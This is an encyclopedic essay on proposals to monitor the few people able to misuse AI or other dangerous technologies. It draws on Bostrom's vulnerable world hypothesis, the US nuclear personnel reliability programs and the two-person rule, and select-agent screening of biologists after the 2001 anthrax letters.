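# Targeted monitoring of highly capable individuals as a safeguard against AI misuse

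## The proposal to watch the few people capable of a catastrophe

Targeted monitoring means screening or watching selected people because of what they are able to do, whereas mass surveillance covers everyone. Some researchers and policy writers recommend targeted monitoring as a safeguard against catastrophic misuse of artificial intelligence (AI), meaning its deliberate use to kill or harm very large numbers of people. They worry, for example, about a terrorist who gets an AI model's help in designing a pathogen, or an insider who could use their authorised access to do harm.

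The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Surveillance Ethics* defines surveillance as close and sustained attention to a particular person or group, for a particular reason. A camera over a laboratory bench fits that definition, but a single background check hardly does. Proposals for AI often mix one-time checks with sustained monitoring, and it matters which one a writer means.

### The argument and its assumptions

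The case for targeted monitoring has four steps.

1. Some technologies would let a small group, or even one person, do enormous harm. This assumes that attackers would keep an edge over vaccines, software patches and other defences.
2. Few people have both the skill and the access to use such a technology. This assumes that someone can work out who those people are, and that their number stays small.
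3. Watching a few people costs less liberty than watching everyone. This assumes that the cost depends mainly on how many people the watchers cover, and much less on how closely they look at each one.
4. Therefore governments and companies should watch the few. This assumes that watching would reveal a plot in time for somebody to stop it, that the watchers would not abuse their position, and that no milder measure would work as well.

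Leong (2020), in *Is some kind of minimally-invasive mass surveillance required for catastrophic risk prevention?*, started from almost the same premise but concluded that only mass surveillance could fully prevent an attack with superweapons. Leong argued that these weapons will eventually come within reach of small groups, and that an attack is almost certain once enough groups have them. To limit the loss of liberty, Leong proposed a system that ignores every threat below a certain scale. One commenter preferred limited, targeted systems, modelled on the US rule that gun dealers keep sales records for at least 20 years. Companies selling synthetic biology equipment could keep similar records, but the commenter doubted that this would work for cyber weapons, which people can develop on any ordinary computer. Leong replied that limited systems would probably fail once one person could kill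 tens of thousands or millions.

The two differ mostly on step 2. Watching a short list of people is enough if only a few laboratories have the dangerous capability, but the list would no longer be short if anyone with a laptop had it.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The best-known treatment of step 1 is *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. The hypothesis is that if technological development continues, humanity will at some point reach capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless it leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as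 the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade.

The semi-anarchic default condition is roughly the world as it stands, and Bostrom gives it three features:

- States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that more than 99 per cent of people strongly oppose.
- No reliable mechanism exists for solving global coordination problems.
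- People and states have a wide range of motives, and a few of them would act to destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the "apocalyptic residual".

A thought experiment called "easy nukes" shows how the features combine. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of a nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a battery, a piece of glass and some metal had been enough. Secrecy would fail, because physics students would rediscover the method. Governments could not remove glass, metal and batteries from the economy. Sooner or later somebody would destroy a city out of hatred, for ransom or just to see what happened, and others would follow.

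Bostrom classes this as a "Type-1" vulnerability, in which a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the "apocalyptic residual", the few actors who would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves, makes devastation extremely likely. The easier the technology is to use, the less destructive it has to be to create this vulnerability. Civilisation might well cope if five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear device, but probably not if they could spend that year making a pathogen that kills billions.

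Bostrom finds it plausible that no punishment would deter more than one person in a million, which is over 8,000 people in a world of eight billion. Because threats would not stop them, the state would have to catch them while they prepare, and Bostrom sketches what this might take. Everyone would wear a "freedom tag", a deliberately Orwellian name, around the neck, fitted with cameras and microphones. AI software would interpret the feed in real time and pass anything suspicious to a human "freedom officer", who could question the wearer or send a police unit or a drone. Bostrom calculates that the system would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1 per cent of world output.

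### What Bostrom says about watching only some people

Bostrom also discusses narrower measures than the freedom tag, which gets most of the attention. He writes in his policy summary that targeted interventions can give partial protection, and his first example is background checks and monitoring for staff in some types of biological laboratory.

Bostrom argues that a dangerous technology may be hard to use when it first appears, so that for several years only specialists in one kind of laboratory could misuse it. Screening applicants for those jobs more closely could reduce the risk during that period and give governments time to prepare a more lasting safeguard. He notes that the United States already requires such vetting for people with access to dangerous pathogens, but he sees two gaps in it. The rules differ between countries, so a bad actor can look for a country where they are lax.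 They also focus on physical samples, while the danger increasingly lies in information. The second gap looks worse for AI, since a trained model is a file that someone can copy.

Bostrom expects that after a few cities had been destroyed, the public would support jailing a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter. In a footnote, he suggests a partial alternative to jail, in which only people on a long list of "individuals of heightened concern" would have to wear the tag. They would be on the list because somebody suspects them, whereas the laboratory staff come under scrutiny because of what their job lets them do. Choosing people by suspicion requires some test of intent. The base rate is the share of a group who really are what the test looks for, and a false alarm occurs when a test or an investigator flags an innocent person. With a base rate near one in a million, even a very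 good test would produce mostly false alarms.

Bostrom recommends narrow measures as a prudent first step but does not think they are enough. He warns that they cover only some scenarios and may work only for a while.

Bostrom does not recommend the freedom tag outright. He says it is an open question whether the vulnerable world hypothesis is true, although he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He offers "no judgment about the overall balance" of the arguments on surveillance and global governance. He says that a surveillance system built in advance and kept on standby would amount to "turnkey totalitarianism", a risk even if nobody intends to use it. He suggests designs that would require several independent parties to agree before anyone could turn the system on.

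Critics often present Bostrom's discussion of these measures as advocacy. Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, disagrees with Bostrom on several points but thinks that some other critics have misunderstood him, because the measures he discusses become more drastic only in proportion to the threat. The misreading is easy to make, since Bostrom writes in his policy summary that a general capacity to deal with such inventions "would need" worldwide real-time surveillance, and the caveats come many pages later. He also isn't neutral. He holds that the hypothesis gives a real reason to strengthen surveillance, though other reasons may outweigh it, and that some added risk of totalitarianism might be worth accepting.

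### The Center for AI Safety's call and its warning

The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, endorses the idea more directly. Its paper *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) concludes that society can reduce malicious use through measures such as "carefully targeted surveillance and limiting access to the most dangerous AIs". The paper does not specify whom to watch. Its more detailed suggestions include having companies check customers' identities before giving them access to dangerous capabilities, and tightening access controls on models that are good at biology.

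The same overview warns that governments frightened of terrorism might overcorrect by turning to intense surveillance and trying to keep AI in the hands of "a trusted minority". This could lead to a totalitarian regime that AI helps to keep in place permanently. The overview calls this "top-down" misuse, as opposed to "bottom-up" misuse by terrorists and criminals. Ideally, it says, a democratically accountable body would control the most dangerous systems, and monitoring would stay at the minimum needed to make the risks negligible, with no way to use it against dissent. The proposal for monitoring is compatible with this warning only if someone can build the checks that the warning calls for, and the overview leaves their design mostly open.

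For step 2, Hendrycks and colleagues cite an estimate that 30,000 people have the talent, training and access to create new pathogens, and they expect AI assistants to multiply that figure by orders of magnitude. At Bostrom's rate of one in a million, the expected number of members of the apocalyptic residual among 30,000 people is 0.03, so quite possibly there is nobody to find. If AI increased the group a hundredfold, to three million, the expected number would be three. Both figures assume that biologists are as likely as anyone else to want a catastrophe, which nobody knows. So AI makes the case for monitoring more urgent, but it also makes the list of people to monitor much longer.

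A short list of people to watch may become possible again if the model runs on a company's own servers, because the company can see which accounts are asking for uplift, the added ability to do harm that a person gains from an AI model. This no longer works once anyone can download the model.

### Which people, and what kind of monitoring

Writers who want to watch "the few" may mean any of four groups.

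Staff at frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable models, are the most obvious group to monitor, and the companies have begun to act. *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) reports that Anthropic had hired 33 people for counterintelligence work by mid-November 2026, compared with 14 in 2025 and nine in 2024. *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) reports that researchers called for tighter controls on employees' access after an alleged attempt to make secret recordings at OpenAI. *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (Khawam and Schnabel, 2026) proposes vetting staff according to risk, so that American labs can keep recruiting abroad. Much of this activity aims to protect secrets, which is a different problem from stopping an employee who wants to kill people, although the same access controls might do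 both.

Experts in dangerous fields, such as virologists and skilled hackers, are harder to count. A virologist usually needs a laboratory and an employer, which both leave records, but a hacker needs neither.

Under a practice known as trusted access, a company gives verified users capabilities that it withholds from everyone else. These users have already identified themselves, so the company has a list of people to monitor from the start.

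The fear about researchers who can build stronger AI is often more that they will create a system nobody can control than that they will misuse an existing one. Whether these researchers are few depends on who is counted. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, puts the technical staff of the top AI companies at about 5,000 and the people critical to frontier development probably in the hundreds. It also puts attendance at the top AI conferences at about 70,000, and the number of people with basic technical knowledge of AI in the millions or tens of millions.

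Monitoring itself can mean four quite different things:

- Screening before access, such as a background check on a job applicant. It costs the person relatively little, but it cannot catch someone who changes after being hired.
- Checking during access, for instance by logging what employees or users do with a model, or by supervising scientists at the bench.
- Watching outside work, which may extend to a person's finances, travel, friends and home. A freedom tag worn only by selected people would be the extreme case.
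- Intervening, which runs from refusing a job or closing an account to calling the police. Bostrom mentions one mild form, barring weak suspects from the equipment and materials they would need.

Without the power to intervene, the other three can only deter, and the people Bostrom worries about most are the ones whom nothing deters.

### Whether watching fewer people costs less liberty

The philosopher Katerina Hadjimatheou gives reasons to doubt step 3, which sounds like the safest part of the argument. In *The Relative Moral Risks of Untargeted and Targeted Surveillance* (2014), she argues that more targeted surveillance affects fewer people and is better at detecting wrongdoers, but intrudes further on each person and carries a higher risk of stigma. For example, pulling one passenger out of an airport line implies that the passenger is suspicious, which scanning everyone does not. An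 innocent person who is singled out may feel humiliated and stop cooperating with the authorities.

Losing cooperation would matter a great deal in a small expert community, where colleagues may be the first to notice that something is wrong. Ćirković suggests that heavy surveillance could also create the enemies it is meant to find, because repression may push new people into the apocalyptic residual. This is a hypothesis, since his main illustration is a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, a scientist who turns against humanity after being persecuted. The hypothesis also applies more to states sliding into totalitarianism than to a background check.

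Hadjimatheou's argument is compatible with monitoring experts. She calls surveillance "untargeted" if it covers everyone in a given place or activity, and her examples include in-depth investigations of people taking up posts with high-level security clearance. By her definition, much of what AI writers call targeted monitoring is untargeted, and therefore easier to justify. Speed cameras do not insult drivers, because only drivers can break a speed limit. Similarly, only people with access to a pathogen or a powerful model can misuse that access, and a rule that checks all of them alike singles nobody out. This defence is weaker when the monitors select staff by nationality, which comes close to the profiling she considers most likely to discriminate, or when they investigate matters unrelated to the job.

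## Reliability screening of people who handle nuclear weapons

The US armed forces have run a form of targeted monitoring, the Personnel Reliability Program, since the 1960s. It covers people whose jobs would let them damage, steal or fire a nuclear weapon, whether or not anyone suspects them. Such programs, generally called personnel reliability programs, certify people as fit for dangerous work and keep checking them while they do it. The Energy Department, whose laboratories and plants build and maintain the warheads, runs a similar program called the Human Reliability Program.

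### How the Defense Department certifies people

The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015), a manual last amended in May 2022, sets out the current rules, which apply to people according to the posts they hold. A post is "critical" if its holder has both access to a weapon and technical knowledge of it, can directly or indirectly cause a launch, or controls launch codes. Technical knowledge means knowing enough to arm, detonate or disable a weapon in a way that normal monitoring could miss. Missile crews, bomber pilots and submarine commanders hold critical posts. People in "controlled" posts either have access without technical knowledge, as a crane operator does, or guard the weapons. The program does not cover clerks and cooks without access, even if they work on the same base. Commanders must keep the number of posts to the minimum the mission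 needs, and they review the list every year.

A candidate for one of these posts goes through five steps:

1. Investigators check the candidate's background. A critical post requires eligibility for a Top Secret clearance and a controlled post for a Secret one. Investigators repeat the check every five years.
2. Medical staff trained for the program go through the candidate's medical, mental health and dental records. If the records are inadequate, a medical officer examines the candidate.
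3. The certifying official, usually the unit's commander, reads the personnel file and interviews the candidate in person.
4. The candidate takes a drug test and shows the potential to do the job competently.
5. The certifying official decides whether the candidate is reliable.

The department calls the decision an "overall common sense judgment". The official weighs honesty, mental health, criminal conduct, drinking, security violations and finances. Unpaid debts and unexplained wealth both count against a candidate, because debts create a motive for crime and the wealth may come from crime. The official also looks for allegiance to the United States and a positive attitude toward nuclear weapons duty.

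Members of the program are under constant observation after certification. The official must watch each person's behaviour, on and off duty, often enough to judge it. Members must report anything about themselves or their colleagues that might affect reliability, and they agree to let officials see police records, credit reports and medical files. Some staff who work with command and control systems also face random polygraph tests.

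The certifying official's mildest response to a concern is suspension, which takes a person off nuclear duties for up to three months and can be extended to a year. For decertification, which is more serious, the official explains the reasons in writing, a more senior reviewing official checks the decision, and the result goes on the person's permanent record. Some findings make removal mandatory, including drug trafficking, a severe substance use disorder, or ever having taken a drug that can cause flashbacks. Another is "loss of confidence by the certifying official", so that official's judgment can end a certification even if no other ground applies. The head of the service or agency can reinstate someone once the problem has gone.

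### How the Energy Department's program differs

The Department of Energy's *Human Reliability Program* (2004), a federal regulation since revised several times, covers people who work with nuclear explosives, have access to the most sensitive quantities of bomb material, or know the weak points in the protection of shipments. Before extending the screening to any other kind of job, a manager must consider whether physical or administrative controls could make it unnecessary, and must use those controls instead if they are practicable.

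The Energy Department's medical screening is mostly more demanding than the Defense Department's. Every candidate takes a psychological test and has an interview with a psychologist, then repeats the interview every year and the test every third year. The Defense Department requires a mental health consultation only when the medical evaluation suggests a need for one. Energy Department staff take random drug and alcohol tests at least once a year and must appear within two hours of being called. Anyone off sick for five days in a row has to see the program's doctor or psychologist before returning to normal duties. The Energy Department is more lenient about hallucinogens, requiring five years without use and no later flashbacks, while the Defense Department excludes people for life.

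The Energy Department also gives people a better chance to contest a decision than the Defense Department does. Temporary removal alone is not a reason to cut someone's pay. A person who loses certification has 20 working days to request reconsideration or a hearing before an administrative judge. At the hearing, they can bring a lawyer, call witnesses and cross-examine the other side's witnesses. Either side can then ask an Under Secretary to review the judge's decision. The Defense Department leaves its services to write their own due process rules, and its manual does not provide for such a hearing.

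The rules of an Energy Department hearing still favour the government. The employee must show that the decision was "clearly erroneous" or that extraordinary circumstances justify recertification, and the judge must resolve any doubt against the employee. Evidence that the employee has reformed since the decision does not count. A criminal court could not use such rules, but the employee stands to lose a particular kind of work, not their liberty.

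The Department of Energy's *Zero-Based Regulating* (2026) would have made the regulation expire after five years unless the department renewed it. The department withdrew that rule in July after receiving objections, but a companion proposal with the same aim remained, according to Foley & Lardner's *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating* (2026).

### How many people lose their certification

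*Human Reliability and Safety in the Handling of Nuclear Weapons* (1991), by the Stanford physician Herbert Abrams, gives the fullest public figures for the military program, compiled from the Defense Department's annual reports.

| Year | People in the program | Decertified that year | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 119,625 | 5,128 | 4.3% |
| 1978 | 116,253 | 5,797 | 5.0% |
| 1983 | 104,772 | 5,085 | 4.9% |
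| 1986 | 97,693 | 2,531 | 2.6% |
| 1990 | 66,510 | 1,900 | 2.9% |

Over the whole period the services decertified about 66,000 people. The reasons were drug abuse (30 per cent), mental, physical or character traits that might make them unreliable (20 per cent), courts martial, convictions or contempt for authority (16 per cent), poor attitude (15 per cent), alcohol (11 per cent) and negligence (8 per cent).

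Abrams attributes most of the fall in the 1980s to the drug testing and "zero tolerance" policy that the military introduced in 1981. Surveys support this, with the share of military respondents who said they had used drugs in the past 30 days falling from 27 per cent in 1980 to about 14 per cent in 1985. Screening can evidently change behaviour that is common and that a laboratory can test for.

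The program is now much smaller. *Defense Nuclear Enterprise*, a Government Accountability Office audit carried out for Congress in 2016 and 2017, counted 10,603 people in it at the end of 2016. Another 36,464 were in a separate Air Force program for armed guards. The Air Force had moved its nuclear guards into that program earlier that year because certifying them under two overlapping schemes had left it short of staff. Adding the two figures would not give a total comparable with those for 1990, because the guards' program covers all Air Force security forces, including people who do not work near nuclear weapons. The audit does not give an annual number of decertifications.

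None of these figures measures how many harmful acts the program prevented. Most of the people it removed drank, took drugs, broke rules or disliked the job, and very few of them would ever have tried to misuse a warhead. If Bostrom's guess of one undeterrable person in a million applied to the 66,510 people certified in 1990, the expected number of undeterrable people in that group would be about 0.07. The services removed 1,900 people that year. Those removals may have prevented accidents, which is a large part of the program's purpose, but they are not evidence that it foiled any plots.

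Abrams instead concludes from the same number that at least 1,900 "unstable individuals" were in the nuclear forces at any one time. This seems wrong to me, because the figure counts people the services removed over a year, and many of them had a poor attitude rather than any instability.

Decertification often reflects a temporary problem, which is another reason for caution. In a 2016 review, the Air Force reexamined 3,167 guards who had earlier lost certification or failed to get it, and found that 2,628 of them, or 83 per cent, could now qualify. According to GAO, some had recovered from medical problems, while others had been disqualified under rules that no longer existed, such as one about the effects of hypnosis. The worst cases had probably left the service already, so 83 per cent may overstate the share of all removals that were temporary or unnecessary.

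### Failures among certified staff

The program has also missed people who turned out to be violent. Abrams describes four cases within about a year, all linked to the Bangor submarine base in Washington State, where 1,024 people held certification. In January 1989 an 18-year-old Marine shot himself in a guard tower. That July a technician from a missile submarine suffocated an elderly couple in their home. In August police arrested a reserve officer, formerly a commander at Bangor, for stabbing two people to death. The following January another submarine technician killed two crewmates and a pawnshop clerk, then himself. Both technicians did work involved in launching missiles.

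Recent reviews had found no reason to withdraw certification from any of the four, although two had shown many warning signs. Over several weeks, the Marine had talked of suicide, pushed a threaded needle into his own arms, and insisted that in a past life he had been a soldier who died in the Vietnam War. The second technician drank heavily, carried an unregistered handgun, and claimed to be a trained assassin. Nobody reported this behavior to the officers who could have suspended them. None of the four used a nuclear weapon or is known to have tried, so the cases are evidence of how well the program spots disturbed people, but only indirect evidence about sabotage.

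Later failures involved groups. In January 2014 the Air Force disclosed that missile launch officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had been sharing answers to a proficiency test, and it soon identified 92 officers who had cheated or known about it. In 2018 the Associated Press reported on an LSD ring among airmen at F.E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming, for which the Air Force disciplined 14 people. The military had dropped LSD from its standard urine test in 2006 because hardly anyone tested positive. Investigators found the cheating while pursuing a drug case and the LSD ring after an airman's slip on social media. Personnel had a duty to report on colleagues, but neither case came to light that way.

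In *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (2014), the nuclear security scholars Matthew Bunn and Scott Sagan draw lessons from insider attacks in many kinds of organisation. They warn managers against assuming that background checks will solve the problem, that colleagues will read warning signs correctly, or that staff follow the security rules. One of their examples is Nidal Hasan, the army psychiatrist who killed 13 people at Fort Hood in 2009 after superiors had passed over repeated signs of trouble. They also warn against dismissing the possibility of a conspiracy, since two of Indira Gandhi's bodyguards killed her in 1984. They generally advise using several kinds of protection, so that security does not depend on judging everyone correctly. Because the guide is a collection of past failures, it can show which assumptions have proved dangerous but not how often screening succeeds.

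### When people have reason to hide their problems

A program that relies on self-reporting gives people a reason to keep quiet, because they may lose their jobs if they answer honestly. Strict inspections made this worse. According to GAO, inspectors used to review hundreds of personnel and medical files, and could fault a commander for certifying someone who had performed without problems. They also cited errors as small as the wrong colour of ink on a form. Some units responded by suspending people for every off-base medical appointment, even routine ones.

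The Joint Staff has since made inspections less frequent and told inspectors to rely more on interviews and imagined scenarios. Officials at one missile or bomber wing told GAO that staff had become more comfortable disclosing problems and mistakes. This is fairly weak evidence that fear had kept people from seeking care, because it comes from officials at a single wing and GAO did not measure how many people avoided a doctor. But people have a clear incentive to avoid care when a visit to an optician can lead to a suspension.

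The Defense Department tries to reduce the conflict in a few situations. For example, a victim of sexual assault can report it confidentially, and the medical officer can recommend a suspension without telling the commander why. Someone who seeks treatment after a trauma gets less protection, because the medical officer withholds the details of the trauma but must report the diagnosis if it might affect reliability.

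### The two-person rule

The two-person rule works even when nobody can tell which employee will become disloyal. It requires at least two authorised people to be present whenever anyone has access to a nuclear weapon or its critical controls, and each must know enough to notice if the other does something wrong. The Defense Department also bars two people with only interim certification from forming a team.

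The two-person rule can greatly reduce the risk of sabotage that remains after screening. Suppose one certified person in 10,000 would sabotage a weapon given the chance. If commanders pair people at random and their intentions are independent, the chance that both members of a team are saboteurs is one in 10,000 squared, or one in 100 million. Screening alone would have to become 10,000 times more accurate to achieve the same improvement.

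The rule's main weakness is its assumption that the two people act independently. Friends may recruit each other, as the events at Malmstrom and F.E. Warren suggest, and plotters may arrange to work the same shift. Coercion can also defeat the rule. In 2004 a gang took the families of two officials at the Northern Bank in Belfast hostage and forced both men to help empty the vault. A bored or deferential partner may also stop paying attention. Even so, the rule requires much less of the authorities than prediction does, and it intrudes only on what people do at work.

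Preventing people from acting alone also reduces the number who need screening. Under the Defense Department's definition, someone does not have "access" if certified staff escort or observe them and could detect an unauthorised act. Staff who handle bomb material need certification if they could divert it while acting alone.

### Using AI to look for nuclear insiders

Some researchers hope that software could catch what colleagues miss. Baweja, Barr and Murphy (2025), in *Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Insider Threat*, reviewed the possibilities for Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, which published their report in May 2026. They sort the tools into six groups:

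- Identity checks compare faces and documents with trusted records.
- Trustworthiness systems search background records for concerns and may give each person a risk score.
- Behaviour observation systems learn someone's normal movements and computer use, then flag departures from them.
- Impairment detectors look for signs of fatigue, drink or drugs.
- Access control and patrol systems screen people at entrances and monitor the site.
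- Material accounting systems look for discrepancies that might reveal a theft.

Software is attractive because it can monitor several databases around the clock, and warning signs may be scattered across them. At Bangor, though, colleagues knew the crucial information but had not reported it, so a system that reads records would have had little to detect.

A more general obstacle, according to Baweja and colleagues, is that AI systems have very few known insider attacks to learn from. Developers have to test their tools on substitutes for real attacks, and good results on those may not carry over to a real facility. Missing an insider could have devastating consequences, while an innocent employee could lose their reputation or job over a false alarm. People also tend to trust a machine's output even when it is wrong, and many systems cannot explain their conclusions in a way a supervisor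 could check. The researchers therefore recommend using AI only to aid human decisions. Their concerns apply least to material accounting, because a discrepancy in the plutonium records prompts an investigation without making any particular person a suspect.

### What makes the programs workable

Both programs depend on the government knowing who works with its weapons, which it does because it appoints them to listed posts. A general search for people with nuclear expertise would have no such list to start from, and many proposals to monitor people who could misuse AI might not have one either.

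Staff also accept the intrusion as a condition of the job. An Energy Department employee who refuses to sign the releases cannot do the work but is free to look for another job. Consent means less in the armed forces, because the Defense Department can obtain service members' health information without the authorisation it needs from civilians.

A warhead is kept in a guarded room and cannot be copied, so guards and the two-person rule can protect it even when screening has failed. Neither safeguard would control a stolen copy of an AI model.

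Finally, a single employer controls the job, the workplace and much of the information about the employee. A commander can hear from the clinic, the military police and a person's supervisor, and can suspend that person the same day. The military has less control over reservists, who spend most of their time in civilian life, so the Defense Department tells officials to compensate with extra interviews, record checks and calls to civilian employers. A company that provides a commercial AI model has even less control over its users, because it monitors their accounts but may know nothing about the rest of their lives.

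## Screening biologists after the 2001 anthrax letters

In September and October 2001, somebody posted at least five envelopes of anthrax spores to news organisations in New York and Florida and to two US senators. At least 22 people caught anthrax, and five of them died. The United States tightened its screening of biologists soon afterwards. In 2008 the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) named an Army anthrax researcher as the sole culprit, which started a debate about whether biologists should be subject to a reliability program like the one for nuclear weapons crews.

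### The case against Bruce Ivins

The Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) sets out the evidence against Bruce Ivins, a researcher whom the US Army Medical Research Institute of Infectious Diseases at Fort Detrick, Maryland, had hired in 1980. Investigators scrutinised more than 1,000 people over seven years. In 2007 they traced the spores to a flask labelled RMR-1029, which Ivins had created and maintained. They then checked the alibis, notebooks and emails of the people who could have reached the flask, and ruled out everyone except Ivins. He died of an overdose in July 2008 while prosecutors were preparing to seek an indictment, so the case never went to trial.

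The tracing relied on small genetic differences. The letters contained the Ames strain of anthrax, which came from a dead cow in Texas in 1981 and was later sent to laboratories around the world. When scientists grew spores from the letters on plates, some colonies looked different from the rest because they carried mutations. The FBI tested Ames samples from many laboratories for four of these variants, and the results pointed to RMR-1029.

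In 2011 a National Research Council committee, which had reviewed this work at the FBI's request, found the link weaker than the Justice Department had stated. The same mutations might have arisen independently in another culture, a possibility investigators had not rigorously explored. The FBI's instructions to laboratories were also too imprecise to ensure that they all prepared samples the same way. Even if the flask was the source, somebody must have grown new spores from it, and the committee could not say whether that took a few days or several months, or how much skill it required. The Associated Press (2011) quoted the committee's chair as calling the evidence "consistent with their conclusions but not as definitive as stated".

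The committee took no view on Ivins's guilt and did not review the ordinary detective work, which included records of his late hours in the laboratory before each mailing. The FBI may well have found the right man, but the lessons people have drawn from Ivins's life depend on his guilt.

### What the Army's screeners missed

In 2009 a federal judge authorised a panel of nine, mostly psychiatrists, to study Ivins's medical records. This Expert Behavioral Analysis Panel published its findings in March 2011. CBS News reported in *Panel* (2011) that the panel concluded Ivins already had a long history of mental illness when the Army hired him, and that this would have disqualified him from a Secret clearance, and therefore from access to anthrax, if anyone had known.

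Ivins left the history off his annual medical forms. But he named a psychiatrist he had seen about a year before he was hired, and he signed several waivers that would have let investigators read his records. They never interviewed the psychiatrist or asked for the files. In a passage that Good Morning America quoted, the panel said the information was "readily available in the medical record".

Colleagues also did not report Ivins's deterioration, which many of them saw in his last months at work. He once had a black eye from a drunken fall. The Army granted him a security clearance in September 2004, three years after the letters, and did not require periodic reinvestigations until 2009. It withdrew his access to the Ames strain in November 2007, after the FBI had searched his house. He kept access to other laboratories until March 2008, when he failed to report an accident promptly.

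The panel reviewed the case in hindsight and assumed Ivins was guilty, and its chairman had advised the FBI on it. Because the panel studied only one man, it could not determine how many harmless scientists have similar records. According to the Virtual Biosecurity Center's *Amerithrax* (2012), no member of the panel believed that a psychological profile of a bioterrorist exists. The panel's most convincing finding, which does not depend on such a profile, is that the investigators had a psychiatrist's name and permission to read the records but did not follow up.

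### The cost of suspecting Steven Hatfill

Before the FBI settled on Ivins, it spent years investigating another scientist, Steven Hatfill. The public learned in August 2002 that he was a "person of interest". The Department of Justice lists several reasons he drew attention. Many people had told the FBI they suspected him. He had worked at Fort Detrick from 1997 to 1999, with almost unrestricted access to the Ames strain. He seemed to know how someone could spread anthrax by post, and in 2001 he had filled several prescriptions for Cipro, an antibiotic that treats anthrax.

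All of this had an innocent explanation. Biodefence specialists often devised such attacks for training exercises, and Cipro was a suitable treatment for Hatfill's persistent infection. The FBI excluded him only after it had traced the spores to the flask RMR-1029, because he had never had access to the rooms where the Army kept it. In 2008 the government settled his lawsuit for several million dollars.

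Hatfill attracted suspicion largely because of his expertise. Anyone who looks for people able to carry out an anthrax attack will find anthrax researchers, whose normal work can look like preparation for a crime. A routine check of every researcher does much less damage to an innocent person than an investigation that becomes public.

### How the FBI screens people who handle select agents

"Select agents" are pathogens and toxins that the US government lists because they could severely threaten people, animals or plants. They include anthrax, the Ebola virus, ricin and foot-and-mouth disease. Before 2001 the rules mostly covered shipments. Laws passed in 2001 and 2002 require every institution that possesses a select agent to register, and bar certain people from access. The FBI checks each applicant in a "security risk assessment", and the law excludes anyone who:

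- is under indictment for, or has been convicted of, a crime punishable by more than a year in prison
- is a fugitive, uses illegal drugs or is in the country unlawfully
- is a citizen of a country that the US considers a sponsor of terrorism, unless they are a permanent US resident
- has a dishonourable discharge from the armed forces
- has a formal ruling of mental incapacity against them, or a past committal to a mental institution
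- is reasonably suspected by a federal agency of terrorism, of knowing involvement with a violent organisation or of working for a foreign power.

The applicant gives fingerprints and answers questions, and the FBI searches its databases. The check involves no interview, medical examination or drug test, and nobody judges the applicant's overall character the way a commander does for nuclear weapons staff. Voluntary psychiatric treatment does not count against an applicant, so the years Ivins spent seeing psychiatrists would not have been enough to exclude him.

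The FBI also practises continuous vetting, meaning repeated or automatic checks after the first clearance. It receives an alert if police arrest and fingerprint an approved person. By 2009 it was also checking approved people's names against a terrorism watchlist and other databases about every six months. Approval lasted five years at that time and now lasts three.

Very few people fail the screening. The National Research Council's *Responsible Research with Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2009) reports 192 refusals in 31,349 applications, or 0.6 per cent. Appeals could only correct factual errors, yet 22 of the 58 people who appealed won, which is a high error rate among contested refusals.

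The numbers of people approved and refused have both stayed low. The Federal Select Agent Program reported that 8,902 people had approval at the end of 2024, up from 8,599 in its 2023 figures. It refused 18 people in 2024, and has refused between 10 and 30 a year since 2015. Of the 18, seven were in the country unlawfully, six had criminal convictions, three used illegal drugs, one was under indictment and one had been formally found to lack mental capacity, while none was refused as a suspected terrorist or foreign agent.

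The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government, took the low refusal rate as a sign that institutions were already turning away unsuitable people. The National Research Council pointed out that an overly lenient check would produce the same figures, and that nobody knows how many dangerous people apply. The Council's reading is better, because a refusal rate does not measure how many dangerous people were approved.

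### The 2009 dispute over a reliability program

After the FBI named Ivins, the government asked the NSABB how to ensure that people with access to select agents were reliable. One option was a national program like the nuclear one, with psychological tests, credit checks, security clearances and constant observation. Some federal laboratories, including the Army's, already had such programs.

In *Enhancing Personnel Reliability among Individuals with Access to Select Agents* (2009), the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) advised against making a personnel reliability program compulsory everywhere, partly because of the materials involved. A nuclear laboratory can track its plutonium by inventory, but an inventory is much less useful for bacteria because a biologist can grow a large quantity from a tiny sample. Most select agents also occur in nature, so even perfect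 laboratory security would remove only part of the risk.

The NSABB also doubted that the tests would work. It listed desirable traits, such as emotional stability and resistance to coercion, and looked for ways to measure them, but found little evidence that any available test could identify a person who would misuse a pathogen. Psychological tests can often detect major mental illness, but detecting malevolent intent seemed extremely difficult, if not impossible. Credit checks were close to useless because the finances of graduate students and professors differ so much that the same level of debt would mean different things for each group.

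The NSABB's third concern was that screening could harm science. Almost all research on select agents is unclassified, and much of it takes place in universities. The board feared that talented young researchers would choose other fields and that work on vaccines would suffer or move abroad. It also thought that heavy screening might increase the danger from insiders by isolating them from other scientists.

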